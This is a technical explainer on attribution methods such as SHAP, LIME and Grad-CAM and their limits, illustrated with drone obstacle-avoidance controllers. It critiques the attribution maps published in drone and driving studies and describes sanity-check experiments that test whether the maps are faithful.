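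### Shapley values

The seemingly simpler method of hiding one region at a time can completely fail to measure what each region contributes. For example, an "either-cue" controller might turn a drone at 20 degrees per second if it detects a tree, the tree's shadow or both. When both are visible, hiding either one leaves the turn rate at 20 because the controller still detects the other, so both score 0. The gradient is also 0 for both, because a tiny change to any pixel leaves both cues visible.

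Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and they knew which words these were. Removing words one by one did poorly at finding them in decision trees, because changing one word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the classifiers used.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids the problem with its game-theoretic rule, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Let N be a set of M regions and v(S) the command when only the regions in the subset S are visible. The score of region i is

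$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the command when region i is added to the regions in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i. This is equivalent to revealing the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes.

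For the either-cue controller, let v be the turn rate against an otherwise empty scene. Whichever of the tree and the shadow appears first adds 20, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each adds 10.

Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** this is another name for completeness.
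- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input being explained scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't settle what the model should receive in place of a hidden region.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient has both. SHAP agreed with people's answers much better than the alternatives did. This is stronger evidence than a heat map that looks right, because the participants knew how the score worked. But Shapley values are easy to misread. When a patient has both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of adding 5 if it comes first and subtracting 3 if it comes second.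 That value is positive even though curing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

### What equal scores leave out

LIME also gives the tree and shadow 10 each if it uses all four combinations of hiding and showing them, weights the four images equally and applies no penalty. Its linear model has an intercept of 5, so it predicts 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 for the actual image, where the controller turns at 20. No coefficients fit all four images exactly, because the effect of the tree depends on whether the shadow is visible.

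A controller that adds 10 degrees per second to its turn rate for each cue gets the same scores as one that turns only if it detects both cues.

| Controller | Neither | Tree only | Shadow only | Both | Shapley values | LIME scores | LIME intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 5 |
| Each cue adds 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0 |
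| Both cues needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | −5 |

On an overcast day, when the tree has no shadow, these controllers would turn at 20, 10 and 0 degrees per second, and the last would fly into the tree. All three have the same heat map in sunshine, so readers can't tell from the Shapley values or LIME's scores whether one cue would be enough. LIME's intercept differs between the controllers, but heat maps don't display it. Reporting the quality of the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would help only partly, because the linear model accounts for two thirds of the variation in the commands both when either cue is enough and when the controller needs both.

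LIME's default weights can change the result for the either-cue controller much more. If the tree and shadow are the only two superpixels, a copy that hides both has a weight of about 0.0003, compared with 1 for the full image. The other three copies all produce a turn rate of 20, so a flat line fits them almost perfectly and each cue scores about 0.02. If the image has 58 other superpixels that don't affect the command, most copies hide about half the superpixels, so the weights hardly depend on whether the tree and shadow are hidden. Their scores then return to nearly 10.

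The scores also depend on how the software divides the image. Suppose it splits the tree into two superpixels and the controller reacts to either half. With equal weights, LIME gives 5 to each half of the tree and 5 to the shadow, while the Shapley values are about 6.7 for each of the three. The tree's share of the credit rises from half to two thirds under both methods, although neither the controller nor the scene has changed.

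### KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP

The Shapley formula requires computing the model's command for every subset of regions. An image with 60 superpixels has 2⁶⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁸, so software has to approximate the Shapley values.

KernelSHAP does this by fitting a linear model to altered copies, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the coefficients of this model equal the Shapley values. A copy that shows the subset S gets the weight

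$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

KernelSHAP's weight is infinite when the copy shows all or none of the regions, which forces the linear model to match the controller exactly in those two cases. For the either-cue controller, the model must predict 0 for the empty scene and 20 for the full one. It splits the 20 equally between the cues, so it predicts 10 for each cue alone, when the real command is 20. All of KernelSHAP's error is therefore on the two images with one cue, whereas LIME's is spread over all four images.

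KernelSHAP is exact if it uses every subset. Otherwise it uses a sample of them, and the scores vary somewhat from run to run. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. They still used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of small handwritten digits.

Deep SHAP is much faster because it uses the network's internal structure. Like DeepLIFT, it starts from a reference input and works backwards through the network. For each simple component, such as a ReLU, it calculates how much of the change from the reference each of the component's inputs accounts for, then chains these results back to the pixels. This takes one backward pass per reference, and He and colleagues chose Deep SHAP for their drone because of this speed. The scores still add up to the output minus the reference output,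 but individual scores are approximations because the chaining treats the network as if it were linear.

The size of Deep SHAP's error can depend on how the network computes a function. For the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), with readings of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. If the network computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Deep SHAP gives 1 and 0. If it uses max-pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs, to compute the same minimum, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 and 1/2. Deep SHAP therefore lacks implementation invariance, like DeepLIFT, although exact Shapley values have it.

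### What stands in for a hidden region

Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values depend on the baseline, which here is whatever replaces the hidden regions. The either-cue controller's scores of 10 and 10 are relative to an empty scene, and this comparison explains why the drone is turning at all. If the baseline were an image of a different tree with its own shadow, both scores would be 0, because hiding the current tree would only put another one in front of the drone.

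Sarpong and Commey list black images, blurred copies, the average of the training images and samples from the training data as common references. The average image is convenient because each copy of the input has to be filled only once, but Lundberg and Lee note that using it in place of many samples assumes that the model is linear. The average of thousands of depth images also shows a middling distance everywhere, and an avoidance model might react to that as it would to a wall.

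Samples from the training data raise a harder problem, which is whether the fill should be consistent with the parts that remain visible. With independent filling, the software draws the hidden regions from other frames without regard to what is visible:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

With conditional filling, it uses only values that occur together with the visible regions:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

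Here $x_S$ is the visible regions of the current image, and $X_{\bar S}$ is values for the hidden regions drawn from the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling, but they approximate it by assuming that features are independent. The two versions give the same scores if the features are independent, but neighbouring regions of a camera image depend on each other.

A "shadow-only" controller shows how much the versions can differ. It turns at 20 degrees per second when it detects a shadow, doesn't turn otherwise, and ignores trees. In its data, trees and shadows always appear together, in half of all frames, so its average turn rate is 10 degrees per second. When both are visible, the scores must add up to 10, the difference between its turn rate and the average.

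With independent filling, revealing the tree doesn't change the expected turn rate, because the shadow is still present only half the time. The tree scores 0 and the shadow 10. With conditional filling, revealing either one means the other must be present too, so whichever is revealed first raises the expected turn rate from 10 to 20. Averaged over both orders, each scores 5, so the tree gets half the credit even though the controller ignores it.

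| Method | Either-cue controller (tree, shadow) | Shadow-only controller (tree, shadow) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 0, 0 | 0, 20 |
| LIME with equal weights | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Shapley values against an empty scene | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| SHAP with independent filling | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| SHAP with conditional filling | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Conditional filling gives the same scores for both controllers, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the drone would still detect a tree that casts no shadow.

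Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same kind of example to argue for independent filling. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers a program receives as input. Trees cause shadows in the world, but the controller's input values can be set in any combination, and its command depends only on those values. They argue that to find out what an input value does, one should change it without changing the distribution of the others. They therefore regard the independent version as the right definition, not just an approximation to the conditional one, and warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

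The case for conditional filling is that independent filling creates inputs that never occur, such as a shadow with no tree, so the scores may reflect behaviour that would never arise in flight. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work arguing that independent filling can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Conditional filling uses realistic images, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it requires estimating how the hidden features depend on the visible ones. This is very difficult for images, which have thousands of pixels.

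*Causal Shapley Values* proposes another option for users who know how the features affect one another. Its scores measure a feature's total effect, including any effect it has by changing other features, and split that total into direct and indirect parts. If the user specifies that trees cause shadows, the tree in front of the shadow-only controller still scores 5, but the whole score is indirect. This helps assess the claim that the drone would have flown straight on without the tree, since removing a real tree would also remove its shadow.

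Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument about how to identify the pixels the model uses, since a method fails at that task if it gives credit to a tree the model doesn't use. Conditional filling is better suited to measuring how much seeing the tree would help someone predict the drone's next command.

### The impossibility theorems

Even after a user chooses a baseline, there are limits to what they can infer from the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved such limits for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent filling are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional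 filling but did not prove them.

Suppose a pixel in a depth image has a value of 2 metres, the baseline is 10 metres, and the pixel's contribution to the turn rate doesn't depend on the other pixels. If it contributes 12 degrees per second at 2 metres and 2 at 10 metres, its score must be 12 − 2 = 10. But the score doesn't determine how the turn rate changes if the obstacle moves slightly. One controller might turn harder as the obstacle comes closer than 2 metres, another might turn less, and a third might not react until the distance has changed by half a metre. All three would have the same score, because it depends only on the contributions at 2 and 10 metres.

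Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by proving that, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both. Their theorems make two assumptions. First, the feature can be varied around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. Second, the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

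To show what this means for a user, they treat the user's inference as a test between two possible behaviours, such as "the command reacts to this pixel" and "it does not". Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers when the pixel does and doesn't matter. For any test that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores would do equally well, with 0.5 for each. A score of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score does not show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

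These guarantees cover the worst case, which a trained network may not be. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways, first with a family of one-input models, $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range and tested whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

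The image result is less damaging for avoidance models than it sounds, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested single pixels, while an engineer usually wants to know about a whole tree. Their version of LIME also added noise to the pixels instead of hiding superpixels. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if a region takes exactly its baseline value, because the baseline then lies inside the range in question. Shapley values can still mislead on that question, though. In the either-cue controller, the tree scores 10 but hiding it changes nothing.

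### What does work, and the replies

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a small enough change, the plain gradient distinguishes a pixel that affects the output from one that does not.

For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. If the output cannot change faster than a known limit L, the chance of detecting that a feature matters after n random trials is at least

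$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

where δ is the size of the range tested and ε is the smallest effect that the user cares about. This test never reports an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, a range of 5 per cent and an effect of 1 per cent, five trials on one pixel are enough to exceed 90 per cent. But the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, and for ten pixels it is roughly 20,000. The test is much cheaper if the engineer cares about only a few specific changes. Four images were enough to describe the either-cue controller completely.

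Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier shown that an attribution method can expose a fault in a particular model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's maps, and 25 did afterwards. This result is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for every model but allow a method to succeed on some. The experiment involved a single strong cue, so it did not raise the problem of two cues that can replace each other.

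*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the impossibility result as too weak. It describes the theorem as showing that linear explanations cannot capture highly non-linear models, which it considers unsurprising, and presents its own proof that attribution fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its description of the theorem is not quite fair, because for a single feature the construction by Bilodeau and colleagues needs only two straight pieces outside the range in question, and their result for $ax^n-x$ concerns even simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* also faults them for offering no clear way forward, although they recommend repeated model runs.

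The theorems concern what a user can infer from attribution scores, and they would hold even if every complete and linear method gave identical scores. They therefore don't prove that attribution methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite them as proof of this. Methods do often disagree in practice. When Sarpong and Commey compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

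As a remedy, *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features together. With an empty scene as the baseline, the tree and shadow would get a single score of 20 for the either-cue controller, which is correct because hiding both would prevent the turn. The shadow-only controller would produce the same score, so an engineer would still have to hide the shadow on its own to find out whether the drone is safe on an overcast day.

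## Attribution maps published with drones and driving models

Engineers who build avoidance and driving models sometimes publish attribution maps with them, often to make the models easier to trust. For example, Luo, Green and colleagues set out in *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy* (2018) to use such visualisations to increase trust in the safety of a camera-guided drone. In six studies from 2019 to 2026, researchers mostly looked at whether the maps' bright regions fell on sensible objects, and none reported testing whether the model's command depended on those regions.

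### SHAP-CAM on a drone

He et al. give the most detailed explanations of individual commands. They trained their drone in AirSim, a flight simulator, on a square field 200 metres wide. Each flight started at the centre, with a goal 70 metres away. The drone earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and penalties for coming within five metres of a stone. After about 1,000 training flights, it reached the goal without a collision in about 75 per cent of test flights.

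Their explanation method, SHAP-CAM, relies on the fact that the later layers receive only the average of each final feature map, along with the six state numbers. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the current input and on the reference input.
2. Use Deep SHAP to score each average and each state number by its contribution to one command.
3. Multiply each feature map by the score of its average, then add up the results to make a heat map.
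4. Report the contributions of the state numbers in words.

Because the image features and the state numbers get scores in the same units, an engineer can tell when the image was not the main cause of a command, which Grad-CAM alone would not show.

The software describes each command by comparing it with the network's command for the obstacle-free reference input, so "slow down" means slower than 3.71 metres per second, whatever the drone's current speed. If a drone had just taken off and was accelerating to 3 metres per second, the software would describe its command as "slow down".

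He and colleagues discuss three moments from one flight:

| Time step | Command, in words | Main cause according to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow down, keep altitude, turn right | Angle to the goal |
| 53 | Slow down, climb, turn right | Image features |
| 89 | Slow down, climb, turn left | Image features |

At step 0 the drone was not facing the goal, so it makes sense that the goal angle accounts for the turn. Someone who saw only a heat map of that frame might have looked for an obstacle where the map was brightest.

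At step 53, a stone was close. The feature that contributed most to slowing down was active on the stone's left and right edges. Another, active on the stone and some of the ground, contributed to the climb. A third, active on the stone's right edge and the free space behind it, contributed to the right turn. This plausibly explains how a network that receives only averages could choose a side. But He and colleagues inferred what the features meant from activations at two moments. The third feature might respond to right-hand edges, open space, or any sudden jump in depth, and two frames are too few to tell which.

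They also summarised the scores over 20 flights, or 2,858 time steps. Image features contributed most to the forward speed, and the goal angle contributed most to the turn rate. For the climb speed, the image features rank first in their text, but the distance to the goal ranks first in the caption of their chart. The goal angle's score for the turn rate rose with the angle itself, as expected of a controller that turns towards its goal. These averages are weak evidence about avoidance, because if a drone spends most of a flight in open space, the goal angle can rank first overall even if the image determines every turn near a stone.

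SHAP-CAM's heat map can also mark the wrong part of the image even when the SHAP scores behind it are correct and complete. Suppose one feature map responds to open ground, and each unit of its average adds 2 metres per second to the forward speed. The average is 1.0 in the reference image and 0.6 when a stone hides some of the ground. The feature's score is then 2 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.8 metres per second, which is correct because the drone slowed when less open ground was visible. SHAP-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by −0.8, but this map is active only where the ground is still open. The heat map therefore marks the remaining open ground as the reason for slowing down and leaves the stone blank. Grad-CAM would correctly mark the same ground as a reason to fly faster.

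He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their explanations "don't make sense". They mention this alongside the model's imperfect training, and plan to use the explanations to improve the model. But a nonsensical map could either accurately reflect a badly trained network or misrepresent one that works properly, and retraining would help only in the first case. Telling the two apart requires changing the input and seeing how the command changes, which He and colleagues do not report doing. They also call attribution "pretty shallow" because it doesn't explain how the network combines its features.

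The outdoor flights don't support the maps either, because the published maps describe a different network, one that flew among simulated stones. The network that flew around a real tree outdoors was trained in another simulator, with trees as obstacles, a fixed height and a top speed of 1 metre per second.

### The obstacle and the clutter around it

In *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation*, Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2019) trained a network to keep a drone near other drones without hitting them. The network receives one long greyscale image from six cameras and outputs a three-dimensional velocity. It learned by imitating an algorithm that uses the positions of all the drones.

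They applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, an 8 by 48 grid in which each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The brightest region was near the other drone but not exactly on it, which they attributed to the coarse grid. The map also gave some weight to visual clutter, such as the control room behind the drone. They concluded that the network had effectively learned to locate the other drone.

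Their test flights are better evidence for this conclusion than the map. In one, a drone controlled by the network kept a fairly steady distance from a leader that flew in circles for six minutes. In another, the drone climbed and descended as the leader did. Since the network received only images, it must have been responding to the leader or to something that moved with it.

The flights do not explain why the control room is bright in the Grad-CAM map. The network may have reacted to the room. Schilling and colleagues first trained the network on simulated drones pasted onto photographs of the hall, which should discourage it from using the room as a cue, but they then trained it further on real flights, where some views of the room may have coincided with certain commands. Grad-CAM can also mark cells that have no effect on the output. Covering the control room in recorded images and recomputing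 the velocity would help decide between these explanations, and would take only a few runs of the network.

### Do better models have more focused maps?

In *CMRL*, Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared their drone controller, CMRL, with an earlier one, MAVRL, which also uses depth images. They treated attribution maps that concentrate on obstacles as a sign of a good controller. Among cylinders 1 to 5 centimetres wide, CMRL reached the goal in 77 per cent of simulated flights and MAVRL in 30 per cent. Among cylinders 4 to 5 metres wide, the rates were 79 and 50 per cent.

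CMRL's Grad-CAM maps were brighter on small obstacles and on the outlines of large ones, while MAVRL's were more diffuse. These patterns are, as Hong and colleagues write, "consistent with" CMRL's better navigation, but the bright outlines could also come from how CMRL's image encoder was trained. Before training the controller, Hong and colleagues trained the encoder to reproduce depth images in which they had thickened the edges of obstacles to allow for the drone's size. The encoder may therefore be highly active at edges regardless of how much the controller uses them.

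CMRL also has a memory of earlier frames, which a map of the current frame cannot show. The memory seems to matter most around large obstacles. When Hong and colleagues trained a version without it, the success rate among the widest cylinders fell from 79 to 57 per cent. A version that kept the memory but lacked the edge training succeeded in only 43 per cent of flights among the thinnest cylinders. These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the heat maps of why CMRL works, although they test parts of the system rather than regions of the image.

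Two versions of a car planner drove almost the same, although their attribution maps differed in a similar way. *TuringPAI* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) compares these versions of the planner, which uses seven cameras and outputs 72 positions over the next six seconds. One version compresses the images into fewer features so that the planner can run on the car's own computer. The team used Integrated Gradients to check whether this version still relied on the important visual cues.

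In a daytime left turn, the maps of both versions marked the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. In a left turn at night, both marked the traffic signal and parts of the vehicle in front. The compressed version's maps tended to be more concentrated on such objects and weaker on sky, buildings and vegetation. But its average and final position errors were within 1.2 per cent of the other version's, and a collision detector flagged 0.263 per cent of its simulated frames, compared with 0.258 per cent of the other's. The team describes the maps as qualitative evidence and says only that a bright patch around one additional road user "may indicate" an additional cue.

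Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, found a case where the saliency map shifted in the expected direction but the steering got much worse. They adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian highways, where people drive on the left. The task is more lane keeping than obstacle avoidance, but they measured both the maps and the steering. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate the share of saliency to the left of the lane, averaged over a sample of images.

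| Training of PilotNet | Saliency left of the lane | Mean squared steering error |
|---|---|---|
| American recordings | 25% | 343.59 |
| Mirrored American recordings | 75% | 930.03 |
| American, then Australian recordings | 41% | 4.17 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian recordings | 53% | 3.51 |

Mehraban and colleagues expected left-hand driving to require more attention to the left side of the road. The network with by far the most saliency there made the largest steering errors. They suggest that it had overcompensated, and describe the best network, which had 53 per cent of its saliency on the left, as properly balanced. ResNet, a second type of network, gave similar results. But they could distinguish balance from overcompensation only because they had already measured the steering errors, since the maps alone don't show how much saliency on the left is too much.

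The predictions of the network trained only on mirrored recordings had a correlation of −0.47 with the human driver's steering, so it also tended to steer the wrong way. A share of saliency cannot show this because it only measures where the steering value is sensitive to the image.

*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) examines CIL++, a model that turns images from three cameras into steering and acceleration. The paper reports that the model's attention maps are "far from human-readable" even when the model drives perfectly. These maps show attention weights, which the network computes as it runs to set how much information each image position receives from the others. They do not come from gradients, LIME or SHAP.

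Porres and colleagues therefore trained a version whose attention had to match masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. Its maps were much easier to read, and it drove better, especially when training data were scarce. With 14 hours of recordings, it completed 79 per cent of routes in simulation, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary version. With 55 hours, it completed 73 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary version, and committed fewer driving offences.

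This is good evidence that the masks helped training, but weaker evidence that the new maps show what drives the commands. The masks guided only the last of four attention layers, where each position already contains information from other parts of the image. That layer could attend to a pedestrian's position while using information that came from elsewhere. In one scene, both versions correctly braked for a pedestrian, but a person could interpret only the guided version's map. The ordinary version's unreadable map therefore did not mean that it had missed the pedestrian.

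### What the studies explained and tested

The six studies differ in what their maps explain, and some leave out details that a reader would need to interpret them.

| Study | Model | Method | Output explained | Baseline | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Drone with a depth camera and six state numbers | SHAP-CAM | Each of three commands | Depth image without obstacles, drone at rest, goal ahead | None reported |
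| Schilling and colleagues | Drone with six cameras | Grad-CAM | Velocity, component not stated | Not needed | None reported |
| Hong and colleagues | Drone with a depth camera and memory | Grad-CAM | Not stated | Not needed | None reported |
| Porres and colleagues | Car with three cameras | Attention weights | No single output | Not needed | None reported |
| *TuringPAI* | Car with seven cameras | Integrated Gradients | Planned trajectory | Not named | None reported |
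| Mehraban and colleagues | Car with one camera image | Integrated Gradients | Steering angle | Not named | None reported |

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM explain one number at a time. A trajectory of 72 positions contains many numbers, so researchers have to choose one or combine them. An attribution map for the car's sideways position in two seconds could look quite different from one for its distance travelled in six. The attribution analysis in *TuringPAI* doesn't specify which number or combination it explains. It also shows only the last of the four frames that the planner receives, which leaves out any attribution to the earlier frames.

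None of the six teams used LIME, but six studies are too few to show how often LIME is used on avoidance models. Only He et al. used SHAP, and they applied it to the network's internal features rather than to patches of the image.

### How much a plausible picture proves

A map that marks the obstacle is evidence that the network relied on it only if the map would probably have looked different had the network relied on something else. This is doubtful for depth images. A stone in front of open ground produces the largest jumps in depth in the image, and convolutional layers often respond strongly to such jumps. A method that displayed these responses and ignored the network's command would also mark the stone. A faithful map of a network that used only the gap beside the stone would mark it too, once the software had enlarged the map's coarse grid and blurred the boundary between stone and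 gap.

Readers can also find a favourable interpretation for almost any pattern. If CMRL's maps had been the diffuse ones, someone could have said the controller was considering more of its surroundings. The maps would be more informative if researchers decided in advance which patterns would count against a model. For example, Mehraban and colleagues could have stated beforehand that more than 60 per cent of saliency on the left would be a bad sign, then tested that prediction against the steering errors.

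*TuringPAI* shows only two driving scenes in its main comparison, and He and colleagues discuss only three moments of flight in detail. About a quarter of their test flights failed, but they do not analyse a crash. A few frames from successful trips cannot show how the maps look when the model is about to hit something.

A plausible attribution map can still be weak evidence against some faults. If an engineer suspects that a drone is navigating by a particular building, and a method known to detect such cues gives that building almost no weight in hundreds of frames, the suspicion is less likely to be right. But none of the six studies showed that its method could detect such a cue in its model.

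### Maps as a debugging aid

The best case for publishing or using these maps is that they help researchers choose what to test. Schilling and colleagues needed only one forward and one backward pass to make a map. Testing each of the 384 cells in their grid separately would take 384 runs per image, and testing combinations would take many more. The map narrowed the candidates to a few, including a control room that few engineers would have thought to check.

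An engineer could then replace the control room with other parts of the hall in recorded images and see whether the velocity changes. If it does, the engineer could add more varied backgrounds to the training data and repeat the check. If it doesn't, ruling out the false alarm has taken only a few runs of the network, so a map used this way doesn't have to be faithful every time. In Ribeiro and colleagues' snow experiment, the maps similarly helped by leading more students to suspect a cue that was at fault.

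A more serious problem is that maps can miss cues the model uses. A gradient map can miss a tree when the model's response to it is saturated, and a map computed on a coarse grid can miss a wire. Maps are therefore much better for finding possible faults than for ruling them out, and an engineer who treats a sensible-looking map as a pass may stop looking for faults that the method could not have found.

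Debugging also requires keeping the parts of the map that look wrong. Mehraban and colleagues found some saliency in the background for all four of their PilotNet versions. For part of their analysis, they masked out sky, trees and surrounding objects to compare attention to the road. This was reasonable for their purpose, but an engineer looking for spurious cues should start with the regions they removed. Training a network to produce sensible maps creates a similar problem. Porres and colleagues rewarded CIL++ for attending to pedestrians, so a highlighted pedestrian was partly a product of that reward and a less useful sign of whether the network would brake.

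## Experiments in which the unused regions are known in advance

None of the six drone and driving studies tested its attribution method on a network whose use of the image was already known. Researchers who study image classifiers have done this by cutting a network off from part of the image, replacing its trained weights with random numbers, or planting cues that a network must use to do well.

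### A classifier cut off from the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, a widely used image classifier. In their version, the final feature maps are grids of 14 by 14 cells. The researchers fixed at zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the later layers, then trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Because the upper cells also respond to some pixels below them, only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24 per cent) have no influence on the output.

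The masked classifier's top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of test photographs, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre. The masked network is fairly realistic, and it provably does not use one strip of the image.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unused strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another, which avoids a visible seam. A map that marks the lower animal would be wrong, but it would look plausible because that animal belongs to the predicted category.

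Their measure is the size of the map within the strip divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
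| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the share of a map's squared brightness that falls in the strip, so it should not be read as a percentage of the highlighting. A map of uniform brightness would score 49, because the strip has 24 per cent of the pixels. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5 per cent of its squared brightness in the strip. Grad-CAM's highlighting was therefore mostly in the correct part of the image, although the scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the joined photographs.

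EigenCAM did worse than a uniform map. It shows the dominant pattern in the activations, regardless of how the later layers use them. The comparison did not include VisualBackProp, which also leaves out the later layers.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but it cannot mark some pixels that can affect the output. All nine disconnected rows of cells score zero, and after enlargement the map is blank over 61 per cent of the image. Only 24 per cent of the image has no influence. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37 per cent of the image, can still affect the output through cells higher up. In a drone's network, a low obstacle there could change the command without appearing on the map.

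Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP. These methods' formulas already imply that a region entirely within the strip scores zero, apart from sampling noise in LIME and SHAP. However, SHAP with conditional filling could still give the strip credit. The masked network is therefore a demanding test mainly for Grad-CAM and its relatives.

### The theorem behind the experiment

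Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer. Its weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the output doesn't depend on that half. If the network has more than 20 feature maps, Grad-CAM's average score for a cell has a positive lower bound, which is higher when the image patch behind the cell has larger pixel values. The bound also applies to the unused half. On average, then, Grad-CAM marks every part of the image that isn't black, whether or not this network's output depends on it.

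The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single layer after the pooling, which is why the trained VGG16 matters. It also describes an average over random weights, so it doesn't show that every map of such a network marks the unused half. Part of the effect comes from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. With random weights, a cell's score before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, so the scores would average to zero if the ReLU did not remove the negative ones.

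### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

Building a masked network means training it from scratch. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that works on an existing network and takes minutes:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
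3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant of the experiment randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In both versions, a method that explains what the network has learned should produce a very different map after the randomisation.

In their second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the labels it learned have nothing to do with what the images show. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

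The tests used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens the Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map. Neither failing method's maps changed, even when every weight in the network was random.

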